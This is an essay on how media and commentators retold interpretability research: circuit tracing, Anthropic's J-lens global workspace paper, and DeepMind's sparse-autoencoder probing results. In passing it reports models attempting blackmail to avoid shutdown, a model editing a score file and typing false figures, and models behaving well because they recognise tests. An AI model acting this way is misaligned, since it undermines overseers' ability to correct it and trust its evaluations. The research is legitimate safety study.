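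Headlines were generally bolder than the articles. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* ends by calling the work a "first tentative map". Waters's (2025) *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought* describes "a rare glimpse" and a step toward understanding. TIME's headline, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, hedges with "could". TechSpot said that language models remain among the least understood mass-market technologies.

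Some of the exaggeration came from a researcher. Joshua Batson, a senior member of the Anthropic team, told VentureBeat that planning was "probably happening all over the place". In their paper, he and his co-authors wrote that they suspected similar mechanisms elsewhere but could not guarantee it. He was more precise on a Lawfare podcast, saying the model had learned to plan "at least in this poetry context". The Digital Speaker's *AI Just Got a Brain Scan*, by a consultant who advises governments and companies, tells leaders to grasp that "AI plans responses in advance", although the result concerned only some poems by one model.

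### What the magazine's list says

MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026) includes mechanistic interpretability among the technologies that its journalists expect to matter most. They call the list "educated guesses" about what will bring change, "for better or worse". Inclusion does not mean that a technology works. For example, the list also includes embryo scoring, which is claimed to predict traits such as intelligence, but a columnist in the same issue reports that professional groups consider its predictions unreliable.

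Will Douglas Heaven's entry on interpretability is fairly cautious. He opens by saying that nobody really understands how language models work, and ends by reporting that the field is "split on how far you can go" with the new techniques. In between, he writes that Anthropic traced "the path a model takes from prompt to response", which is too strong because each graph only partly accounts for one token. The entry is also marked "WHEN: Now", while the one for sodium-ion batteries is marked three to five years. A hurried reader could take "now" to mean that companies can already use the method.

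Heaven's entry is titled "Mechanistic interpretability", but it also describes chain-of-thought monitoring, in which researchers read a model's written reasoning. Heaven distinguishes the two by calling monitoring "another new approach". But the entry's most practical success came from monitoring, which OpenAI used to catch a model cheating on coding tests. Anyone who cites the listing as evidence that mechanistic interpretability catches misbehaviour is crediting the wrong method.

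Heaven's longer article in the same issue is even more cautious. He writes that it "may be too soon to tell" whether researchers have now lifted the lid on the black box. He notes that circuit-tracing tools may work less well on reasoning models, which run the whole network many times before they answer. He also quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who objects that Anthropic is learning only about "clone models" and not the ones it sells. His objection is fair for the graphs but less so for the Dallas experiment, where the researchers swapped the features in Haiku itself.

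### From "a kind of microscope" to "reliable microscopes"

Anthropic's researchers introduced the microscope comparison themselves. It may have come naturally to Batson, who worked on computational microscopy before joining the company, according to the introduction to his Stanford talk *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In the paper, the researchers warn, "Like any microscope, our tools are limited in what they can see." The comparison helps explain why a new instrument can lead to discoveries nobody was looking for. But a microscope forms an image of the specimen, whereas these researchers build an imperfect substitute for the model, label its parts and then test their guesses on the original.

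The qualifications on the microscope comparison disappeared gradually. Anthropic wrote of "a kind of AI microscope". MIT Technology Review's first report in March 2025 attributed the comparison to the company with the words "what the firm describes as", according to an excerpt posted by tomatoguy in *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings*. Heaven's entry on the list kept "a kind of". An AI-generated summary attached to a preview of the entry's online version, *Mechanistic interpretability* (2026), describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as developing "tools such as microscopes".

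Clawdio's *Inside the Machine* (2026), a blog post that cites the listing, completes the change with the phrase "reliable microscopes". It calls the field "a practical engineering discipline" and says, "We can now open the hood and watch the engine run." Heaven had used the same image to say that people lack a clear idea of what is going on under the hood. Methods may have improved since the March 2025 papers, but the post's examples still include their rhyme and Dallas question. The post says the Dallas answer is "not direct lookup", which denies the shortcut that Anthropic's summary had only left out.

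Clawdio also tells readers that they can run the tools themselves. They can do so on some small open models, but a company that pays for access to Claude cannot use the tools to inspect it. The documentation for *circuit-tracer* says that the model also needs transcoders that someone has already trained. Anthropic's release announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

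### The listing as a credential

Several sites use the listing to support claims that Heaven did not make. IntuitionLabs' *Understanding Mechanistic Interpretability in AI Models* cites it and says the field has "rapidly matured" into a central pillar of AI safety work. Synthetic's *Mechanistic Interpretability* says that with the listing "the field crossed a threshold". Metavert's *Mechanistic Interpretability* calls it the most promising scientific approach to understanding AI models. That may be right, but a place on a magazine's list doesn't prove it, and a promising approach may still be far from ready to use.

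AINauten's *MIT Names Mechanistic Interpretability a 2026 Breakthrough Technology* credits the university in its headline, which adds authority, though its summary names the magazine. MIT owns the magazine's publisher, an independent non-profit company, but the magazine states that the institute does not always share its views. Reporters and editors chose the technologies, but a buyer who reads "MIT names" will probably imagine a panel of scientists comparing them.

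FoxxeLabs' *Mechanistic Interpretability Breaks Through as 2026's Critical AI Safety Technology* makes the boldest use of the listing, and also credits MIT. It tells European companies to "invest now" and presents the technique as a route, "potentially the only scalable one", to the transparency it says EU law demands. But the method in the circuit-tracing papers did not scale. An expert needed hours for a short prompt and often learned nothing useful, while a bank or hospital may have to account for thousands of answers a day. FoxxeLabs should have asked whether the techniques can scale to the largest models before advising companies to invest, but it raises the question only near the end.

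A compliance team would get better guidance from Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of study notes on the papers. The notes report that only about 25 per cent of prompts yield satisfying insight, a figure Anthropic's public summary left out, and conclude that the method is "good for exploratory research, not batch analysis".

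## Anthropic's global workspace paper and the reports of machine consciousness

Circuit tracing took an expert hours for a single short prompt. On 6 July 2026 Anthropic released a much quicker method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and argues that the patterns it finds do for Claude some of what conscious thoughts do for people. Anthropic published a post for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), alongside the paper. Neither the researchers nor the company claimed that Claude has feelings or experiences, but many people thought they were saying it is conscious.

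### How the J-lens works

A language model multiplies the activation from its last layer by a fixed table of output weights to score every token in its vocabulary. The table doesn't suit activations from the middle layers, because later layers would still change them. The J-lens replaces those later layers with an average estimate of their effect.

To make the estimate, the researchers took 1,000 passages of text. For each one they calculated how much every number in the final activation would change if they slightly changed each number in a middle one. Mathematicians call the resulting grid a Jacobian. The researchers averaged the grids over positions and passages, then used the average to read new activations:

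J = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t) ], for t′ ≥ t

word probabilities = softmax( W × norm( J × h ) )

Here h(t) is the middle-layer activation at position t in the text, h(final, t′) is the final activation at the same or a later position, E means the average, and W is the table of output weights. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns scores into probabilities without changing their order.

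To keep the arithmetic small, suppose each activation has two numbers and the average covers two passages. Semicolons separate the rows of each grid, and the example leaves out the rescaling.

- Grid for passage A: [1 2; 0 0]
- Grid for passage B: [1 0; 2 0]
- Average, J: [1 1; 1 0]
- Activation to read, h: (3, 1)
- J × h = (1×3 + 1×1, 1×3 + 0×1) = (4, 3)

If the output weights are (1, 1) for "spider", (1, 0) for "ant" and (0, 1) for "web", the scores are 7, 4 and 3, so "spider" is first on the list.

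The averaging matters because the same pattern can have different effects in different prompts. When the model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the pattern for "spider" pushes it towards "8". Averaging across many unrelated passages mostly cancels such effects and keeps the most consistent one, which is to make the word "spider" more likely.

The method gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction. J-space is the researchers' name for all the vectors that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The neurons that carry J-space also carry everything else, so it is not a separate part of the network. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in activations at any layer.

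### What the experiments found

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with an equal amount of the rugby direction, the model named rugby. To test whether J-lens directions were special, they split the model's whole pattern for a concept into two parts. The part that J-lens directions could build held only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the much larger remainder at the same strength.

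Another experiment tested whether Claude could control what appeared in the lens. When Claude was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared. When it had to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed in later layers by "seven". Anthropic's post presents this as control "on request", but in an appendix to the paper the researchers report a simpler explanation for much of it. On similar tasks, merely mentioning the target put it in the lens on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Forbidding the model to think about the target did little to keep it out of the lens. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant worked better, so it does have some control.

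The best evidence concerns reasoning. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the middle layers although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer to "6". Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it produces the number of legs.

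Anthropic's post makes the next experiment look more successful than it was. The post gives only one example, in which researchers swapped "France" for "China" and Claude changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match. The paper reports 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, of which 76 succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101. Countries worked best and number words worst, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a form that the lens can't detect.

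The patterns also mattered for some tasks and not others. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one as Claude processed a Spanish passage, Claude said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, in a limited range of layers, and spared the directions for any word the model was about to write. Anthropic inaccurately describes this as "deleting the J-space entirely". In the heaviest version, performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, while performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely fell. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

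### What Anthropic claimed about consciousness

The researchers took their framework from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other systems.

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "conscious". Information is access-conscious if a system can report it, reason with it and use it to guide action. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has many of the functions of access consciousness, but take no position on how access consciousness relates to phenomenal consciousness. They also note that Claude differs from the brain as global workspace theory describes it. Claude has no clearly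 separate specialist systems, and it broadcasts information in a single pass through its layers, whereas signals in the brain loop back.

One experiment could easily have produced a misleading headline. When researchers removed part of the J-space, Claude described its own stream of consciousness in flatter, more mechanical language. But its descriptions of other people, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news, became flatter in the same way. The researchers conclude that the J-space supports language about experience in general. Anthropic includes the comparison with other people in its post.

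Two neuroscientists whom Anthropic invited to comment used much stronger language than the company. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" and write that the researchers "swap conscious contents". They helped develop the modern version of the theory, and they hold that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. Someone who accepts that view has less reason to separate the two senses of "conscious". They still urge caution, because Claude lacks a body and a lasting memory of events, and because activity in its network doesn't sustain itself as it does in a brain. Anthropic's post linked to their commentary, so a reporter who followed the link would have found leading scientists making roughly the claim that the company had declined to make.

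### "Thoughts" and "on its mind"

Anthropic begins its post by discussing the reader's brain. It describes a word as "on [Claude's] mind" when the corresponding J-space pattern is active, and refers to Claude's "internal thoughts" throughout, though it includes a short disclaimer before the experiments and a long section on consciousness after them. Its announcement on X, quoted in Tahir's (2026) *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, starts with how thoughts become "consciously accessible" in people and moves directly to "something similar in Claude".

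There is a good case for using words like "thinking". "Claude is thinking of a spider" implies that changing the spider to an ant should change the answer, and it did. A sentence about projections onto J-lens vectors implies the same, but few people outside the field would understand it. The comparison with human thought also suggested tests, such as whether practised skills would survive the swaps. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, Nanda (2026) agrees that the hypothesis seemed to make useful predictions, but warns against reading too much into explanations that come after the results. Purely mechanical language can also mislead readers into thinking that a model only repeats word statistics.

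The case against everyday words is that they imply more than the experiments tested. A person with something on their mind can normally say how the parts of the thought fit together. The J-lens gives only a list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three. Words such as "noticing" also imply self-awareness. When the researchers told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge and similar targets, the targets appeared in the lens anyway, and "damn" appeared alongside them in 82 per cent of trials. Anthropic writes that this is "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse". The researchers admit in the paper, but not in the post, that they haven't shown that the failure caused the word, which may have been a response to the instruction.

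"Thinking of" is reasonable shorthand when an intervention supports it, as in the spider example. But the post's wording encouraged the reading that Anthropic disclaimed, especially where it suggests self-awareness based on evidence that has a simpler explanation. In the newsletter piece *Mind the J-Space*, Ojha says that Anthropic is careful not to claim that Claude is conscious, but adds "mostly".

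*Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), is harsher and presents the vocabulary as product strategy. It argues that leading models now perform about equally well, and that no benchmark can refute a company's hints that its own model has an inner life. Anthropic does benefit from interest in Claude, but it also published its code and invited outside reviews, including one that questioned parts of its evidence, which would be odd if the vocabulary were a marketing strategy.

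### How the news reported it

Few outlets said outright that Claude was conscious, and many of their boldest phrases had a source in Anthropic's own writing. The Tom's Hardware headline, *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* (Martindale, 2026), carefully attributed the claim to the company and put "thoughts" in quotation marks. The full headline of Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* says that the AI "has created its own brain space". Claude didn't create the J-space, a set of patterns that formed as a by-product of training. Anthropic had described it as having "emerged on its own".

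The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) published an article titled *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」*, or roughly "A piece of 'consciousness' has grown in Claude's brain too". It explains the swap experiments well but makes two mistakes. It says that the J-space uses under a tenth of the computation, when the figure refers to variance in the activations. Anthropic's post makes this mistake easy, since it gives the figure as a share of "overall activity", but a blog post by the software vendor Apolo gets it right. The summary above QbitAI's article also credits Anthropic with stressing that real AI consciousness is still far off, when Anthropic actually said it was unclear whether any experiment could settle the question.

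The law firm Paul Weiss made a subtler error when it titled a podcast episode *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness*. The title implies that consciousness requires the functions that Gurnee and colleagues found, but they say these functions may or may not be necessary for experience. Lawyers who advise companies on AI may well repeat the error.

Other writers stated the distinction in a sentence or two. On the Israeli science site Hayadan, צזנה (2026) put it in the headline, *אנתרופיק חשפה בקלוד ״מרחב עבודה״ פנימי אך לא הוכיחה שהוא מודע לעצמו*, which says that Anthropic found an internal workspace in Claude but did not prove that Claude is self-aware. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, published an explainer, *J-Space*, which says that the work doesn't demonstrate either that Claude has subjective experiences or that it lacks them.

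Huxiu also complained that talk of consciousness had drawn attention away from a more important result about safety tests. The researchers had put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

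Huxiu is right that this result deserves more attention than the consciousness question, but it reports only that Claude made the threat once the patterns were gone. Claude did so in 7 per cent of runs, and in the rest it usually gave ethical reasons for not making the threat. Anthropic was open about the result, describing it at length in its post and calling it concerning.

### IBM's explainer

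IBM's account, *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026), came out a month later, on 10 August. Bergmann begins by explaining that people on both sides had often misread Anthropic as claiming that its models are conscious, when it had claimed only an analogy with one theory of conscious thought. He also explains clearly why the J-space differs from a chain of thought, and why the written reasoning can't always be trusted.

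Bergmann's history of the field is less accurate. He writes that "until now" nobody could make sense of a model's intermediate stages, except those near the very end. Several older methods had already made this possible, at least in part.

| Method | What it reads from a middle layer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | Words, by applying the output weights directly | Mostly noise in earlier layers |
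| Tuned lens (2023) | Words, after a correction trained to match the model's output | Tends to skip the steps and show the answer |
| Probe | Whether one chosen property is present | Finds only what the researcher looks for |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features from a large dictionary | Expensive to train, and each feature needs a label |
| J-lens (2026) | Words, from their average effect on later output | Single tokens only, and some readings make no sense |

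The logit lens is the J-lens without the averaged Jacobian, and Gurnee and colleagues call it very useful in practice. In one of their examples, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red", but gives meaningless fragments in about the first 58 per cent of the layers. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 per cent onwards and mostly misses the intermediate steps. The J-lens did better than both on all six sets of test prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them.

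Gurnee and colleagues credit an earlier team with using the logit lens to find the middle step of a two-step question and then changing that step to redirect the answer. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to read the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. IBM should have known that "until now" was wrong, because it had announced in the headline of its circuit-tracing article the year before that Anthropic had cracked open the black box. It could accurately have written "more reliably than before."

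The summary line above the article is the part most likely to mislead a buyer. It describes the research as a way to understand how language models "think" and "when we can trust them". But Gurnee and colleagues say they would not feel comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch misaligned behaviour. Well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as writing Spanish does.

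### Criticism and better lenses

Nanda, who leads a rival interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thought the evidence for some kind of working memory was strong, especially the swaps in multi-step questions. He and two junior researchers reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, using only 25 passages to build the lens. He wrote that the paper "didn't move me much" on whether models are conscious.

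He is more doubtful about the lens as a tool for investigators. He thinks it is clearly useful for suggesting explanations of what a model did but less useful for confirming them, and he expects false positives. He also questions the blackmail experiment, because suppressing the directions for "fake" and "test" may simply stop the model from writing those words. A model that never writes that it is in a test may behave differently for that reason alone. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested did fall from 71 to 3 per cent.

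In one of the few comparisons with a simple baseline, a reader who commented on the review used a ready-made J-lens to detect when a small Qwen model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, while a method that only weighs the words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control cases with nothing to find, the lens dropped to 0.591, which the commenter counts as chance. This was one informal test on one model, but the lens produced fewer false positives than Nanda expected and had a smaller advantage over the baseline than Anthropic's examples might suggest.

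The lens shows single tokens, so it can miss concepts that take more than one. In the blackmail scenario it showed only "black", because "blackmail" takes more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant for about 12,700 common words, which found "blackmail" but sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Nanda's team found that on ambiguous sentences, Qwen's lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". English has no single token for that phrase, so the lens might never show it for a model with a mainly English vocabulary.

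Later versions address the noise. The R-lens changes how the method passes credit backwards through the network when it calculates the Jacobians, which is meant to make readings from early layers more faithful. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that some positions in the text contributed very noisy values to the average. That October, in *Circuits Updates*, they introduced the J++ lens, which includes the R-lens change. It also sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. Finally, it filters out words that appear for no good reason.

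Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. They ask readers to treat the update like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Cleaner readings would reduce false alarms, but they wouldn't show how the listed words relate to each other or reveal behaviour that bypasses the J-space.

### What a reading tells a company that uses the model

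As with circuit tracing, customers can use the J-lens on open models but not on Claude. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* lets anyone try the spider question on Qwen in a browser. Once someone has built the lens, each reading takes only one multiplication per layer and the output step, so a company could check a lot of traffic.

During Anthropic's checks of Opus 4.6 before release, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false figures. An auditor who saw that word would have a reason to look more closely and would know which part of a long transcript to read first.

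The word alone would not prove bad intent. If a bank used an open model to sort complaints about card payments, "fraud" and "fake" would often appear in the lens because customers write about fraud. The bank would have to measure how often such words appear in harmless cases before it could set an alarm, and Nanda notes that data on false positives is still lacking. The absence of suspicious words would not prove the model safe either. In Anthropic's tests, automated auditors using the J-lens were much worse at spotting reward hacking, in which a model games its score, than at spotting some other problems. Nanda suggests that single words may describe that behaviour poorly.

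The blackmail result matters even to customers who never use the lens. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its safety scores may overstate how well it will behave in ordinary use. Customers can ask the supplier how often the model recognised the tests used for its published scores, and how much those scores changed when researchers suppressed that recognition.

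## Google DeepMind's change of course and the report that interpretability had failed

Most of the retellings described so far made interpretability sound more advanced than it was, but one did the opposite. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, found that a simpler method did better, and decided to do less research on sparse autoencoders. Two months later, an essay for general readers reported that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole. This understatement was especially misleading because the simpler method also uses the model's activations.

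### What DeepMind tested

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could do a useful task better than existing methods. They chose detecting harmful intent, which means recognising when a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. This is hardest when the wording is unfamiliar, as it often is because people keep inventing jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying.

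The team compared two kinds of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in an activation, h. A sparse probe uses only k features from the autoencoder's dictionary and ignores the rest:

linear probe: score = w · h + b

sparse probe: score = w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + … + w_kα_k + b

Each α is again the strength of one feature, and training sets the weights and b. The researchers expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training data. They thought a probe limited to a few concepts, such as danger or violence, would be less likely to do so.

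They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with different jailbreaks. Both sets also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful. For instance, a user might quote a dangerous request and ask only how many words it contained, in the training set, or ask for synonyms of its key words, in the test set.

| Probe | Training prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
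|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit them | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | About 0.001 lower | About 0.04 to 0.05 lower |

The last row suggests that the result arose partly because the autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation had lost some of the information the probe needed. The team suspected that its autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, so it trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap.

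Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. While inspecting the features, they noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the questions in their data were harmless, and all the harmful prompts were instructions. They removed such differences before the main test, which probably helped the linear probe too, though they might never have noticed the problem without the autoencoder.

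### What the team decided

The team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", though it would keep sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a tool. It thought SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and that the field had probably invested too much in them, but it wrote that it did not think they were useless or that everyone should stop working on them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported similar results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested probes in difficult conditions and found that adding autoencoder features to ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. They had hoped for a different answer, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline. Their project was not fully independent of Google DeepMind's, since Senthooran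 Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda took part in both.

Later evidence has also been unfavourable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, used artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found the true features.

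Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that DeepMind's probing test could not show that sparse autoencoders were bad at finding concepts, because even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better sparse probes. Nanda replied that the probing result was only one reason for the change of course. Other reasons included failures on several other tasks, known defects such as missing features, and a shortage of convincing successes.

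Marks also denied that a linear probe counts as interpretability when people use it only to sort prompts and never examine the direction it found. He thought the result had implications for the whole field, because a method that explained nothing had succeeded at the task. Whether or not the probe counts as interpretability, it was the best detector, and a company needs access to a model's activations to run it. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well it worked and recommended probes as low-compute monitors for the most advanced models.

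### Two openings for one essay

Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) appeared on the website of AI Frontiers, an online publication for commentary on AI, and in its newsletter. Both versions are dated 15 May 2025, but their first sentences differ. In the newsletter, they write that DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability. The website version instead refers to "sparse autoencoders, their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability".

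| Text | Who made the decision | What they deprioritised | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's post | The interpretability team | Fundamental research on sparse autoencoders | "For the moment" |
| Newsletter | Google DeepMind | Mechanistic interpretability | Not stated |
| Website | Google DeepMind researchers | Sparse autoencoders | Not stated |

Neither version has a correction note, so it is unclear which came first. The broader wording may be the original, since an editor who noticed the mistake would probably have corrected the website and might have forgotten the newsletter. But the editor could also have made a correct sentence wrong by shortening it for the newsletter.

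Further down, both versions correctly identify sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as the research that DeepMind had deprioritised, so someone who read the whole newsletter could have caught the error, but anyone who read only the opening would have thought that one of the world's leading AI companies was giving up on understanding its models. Even a one-line summary can avoid this confusion. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, correctly states that DeepMind deprioritised SAEs after limited results in safety applications.

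Both versions also omit which method did better. Hendrycks and Hiscott correctly report that sparse autoencoders "underperformed a simple baseline" at detecting harmful intent, but they don't explain that the baseline was a probe on the same model's activations. An official could easily assume that it was a keyword filter or a second chatbot, and conclude that examining a model's internals had been a waste of time.

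### The argument from complexity

The essay's main argument doesn't depend on DeepMind's result. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that modern AI models are complex systems, in which a huge number of small parts interact to produce behavior that no single part explains. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule. People often can't explain their own decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next, so it may be unrealistic to expect a step-by-step account from a system of similar complexity.

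They add an argument about size. The parameters of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte:

1 terabyte ÷ 1 kilobyte = 10¹² ÷ 10³ = 1 billion

If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same things. A summary a billion times shorter than the model must leave things out, probably including the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

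This is a strong argument against expecting a short explanation of a whole model, but a much weaker one against explanations of particular behaviours, which don't have to compress everything else the model can do. For example, "The model identified the animal before counting its legs" is a one-sentence explanation that researchers tested by replacing the spider with an ant. Rare cases are also a problem for every rival method. A company that tests a chatbot only from outside can miss them just as easily.

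Hendrycks and Hiscott support the theory with a list of disappointments. One of their best examples is DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding components that seemed responsible for one task, but those components explained the behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly. The list also includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a decision. These belong to post-hoc explainability, so their failure is weak evidence against attempts to trace a model's internal computation.

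They conclude from this record that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", which is too strong. DeepMind's post, one of their own examples, reports that sparse autoencoders helped the team find faults in its data. It also mentions possible uses in auditing models and forming hypotheses about collections of text.

In their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which treats patterns across many neurons as the basic unit and changes them to make a model more honest, for example, or harder to jailbreak. They write that "we" have used the approach since the original paper on it, so they are also promoting their own research. Because this approach still involves looking inside models, anyone who cites the essay as proof that nothing useful can come from a model's internals has misread it.

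Two readers replied beneath the newsletter. One objected that representation engineering makes its own doubtful assumption, that a concept such as honesty corresponds to a fixed direction in every context. The other had studied a small Llama model fine-tuned on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Of 15 features, 13 had almost no effect when removed one at a time, which supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. But the reader then found five groups of features that were active together, and three of these groups had between two and seven times the effect of the best single feature. The result is informal, but it suggests that the two approaches overlap, since the reader used sparse autoencoders to find the kind of patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study.

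### DeepMind's second change of direction

The newsletter's sentence was wrong in May 2025 but came closer to the truth later that year. By July, when the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had stopped hoping that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models and was arguing for useful partial understanding. On 1 December his team made this its official approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which announced a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. The team describes the new programme as something broader than mechanistic interpretability.

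Researchers following the programme start with a safety problem and choose a measurable task that stands in for it. Suppose the problem is that future models may behave well only in situations they classify as tests. Researchers can't experiment on future models, so they take a current model that does this and try to remove the behaviour. They begin with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and try more complicated ones only if those fail.

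Nanda and colleagues adopted this rule partly because of their own mistakes. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged their progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score would let people do. The team learned much more when it tested the autoencoders on tasks such as detecting harmful intent.

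Their favourite example comes from Anthropic, which ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts to steer the model away from recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

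Nanda and colleagues take this to show that researchers can do useful work with very incomplete understanding. They note that sparse autoencoders, despite years of effort, did not beat this simple form of steering. As in Anthropic's blackmail experiment with the J-lens, the intervention may have had side effects. The 8 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that the original zero was misleading, but a less reliable measure of how the model ordinarily behaves.

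The team was disappointed only with the larger goal of full reverse-engineering. Its list of achievements includes finding implicit planning, extracting hidden goals and explaining some cases of deception. It says it can't rule out success at full reverse-engineering and does not want everyone to stop trying.

Some researchers think the new approach gives up too much. One commenter on the Alignment Forum argued that people can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin working only on plans expected to produce useful results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who judge every method by its performance on a task will keep whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. DeepMind would reply that understanding can itself be the task. It cites an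 experiment in which researchers had to find a model's hidden goal.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that combines the old aim of reading activations with the new emphasis on practical tests. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary English. A second copy tries to recreate the activation from that description, and the description receives a high reward if the result is close to the original. Subhash Kantamneni, a lead researcher on this method, had also led the negative study of sparse autoencoders the year before.

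The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

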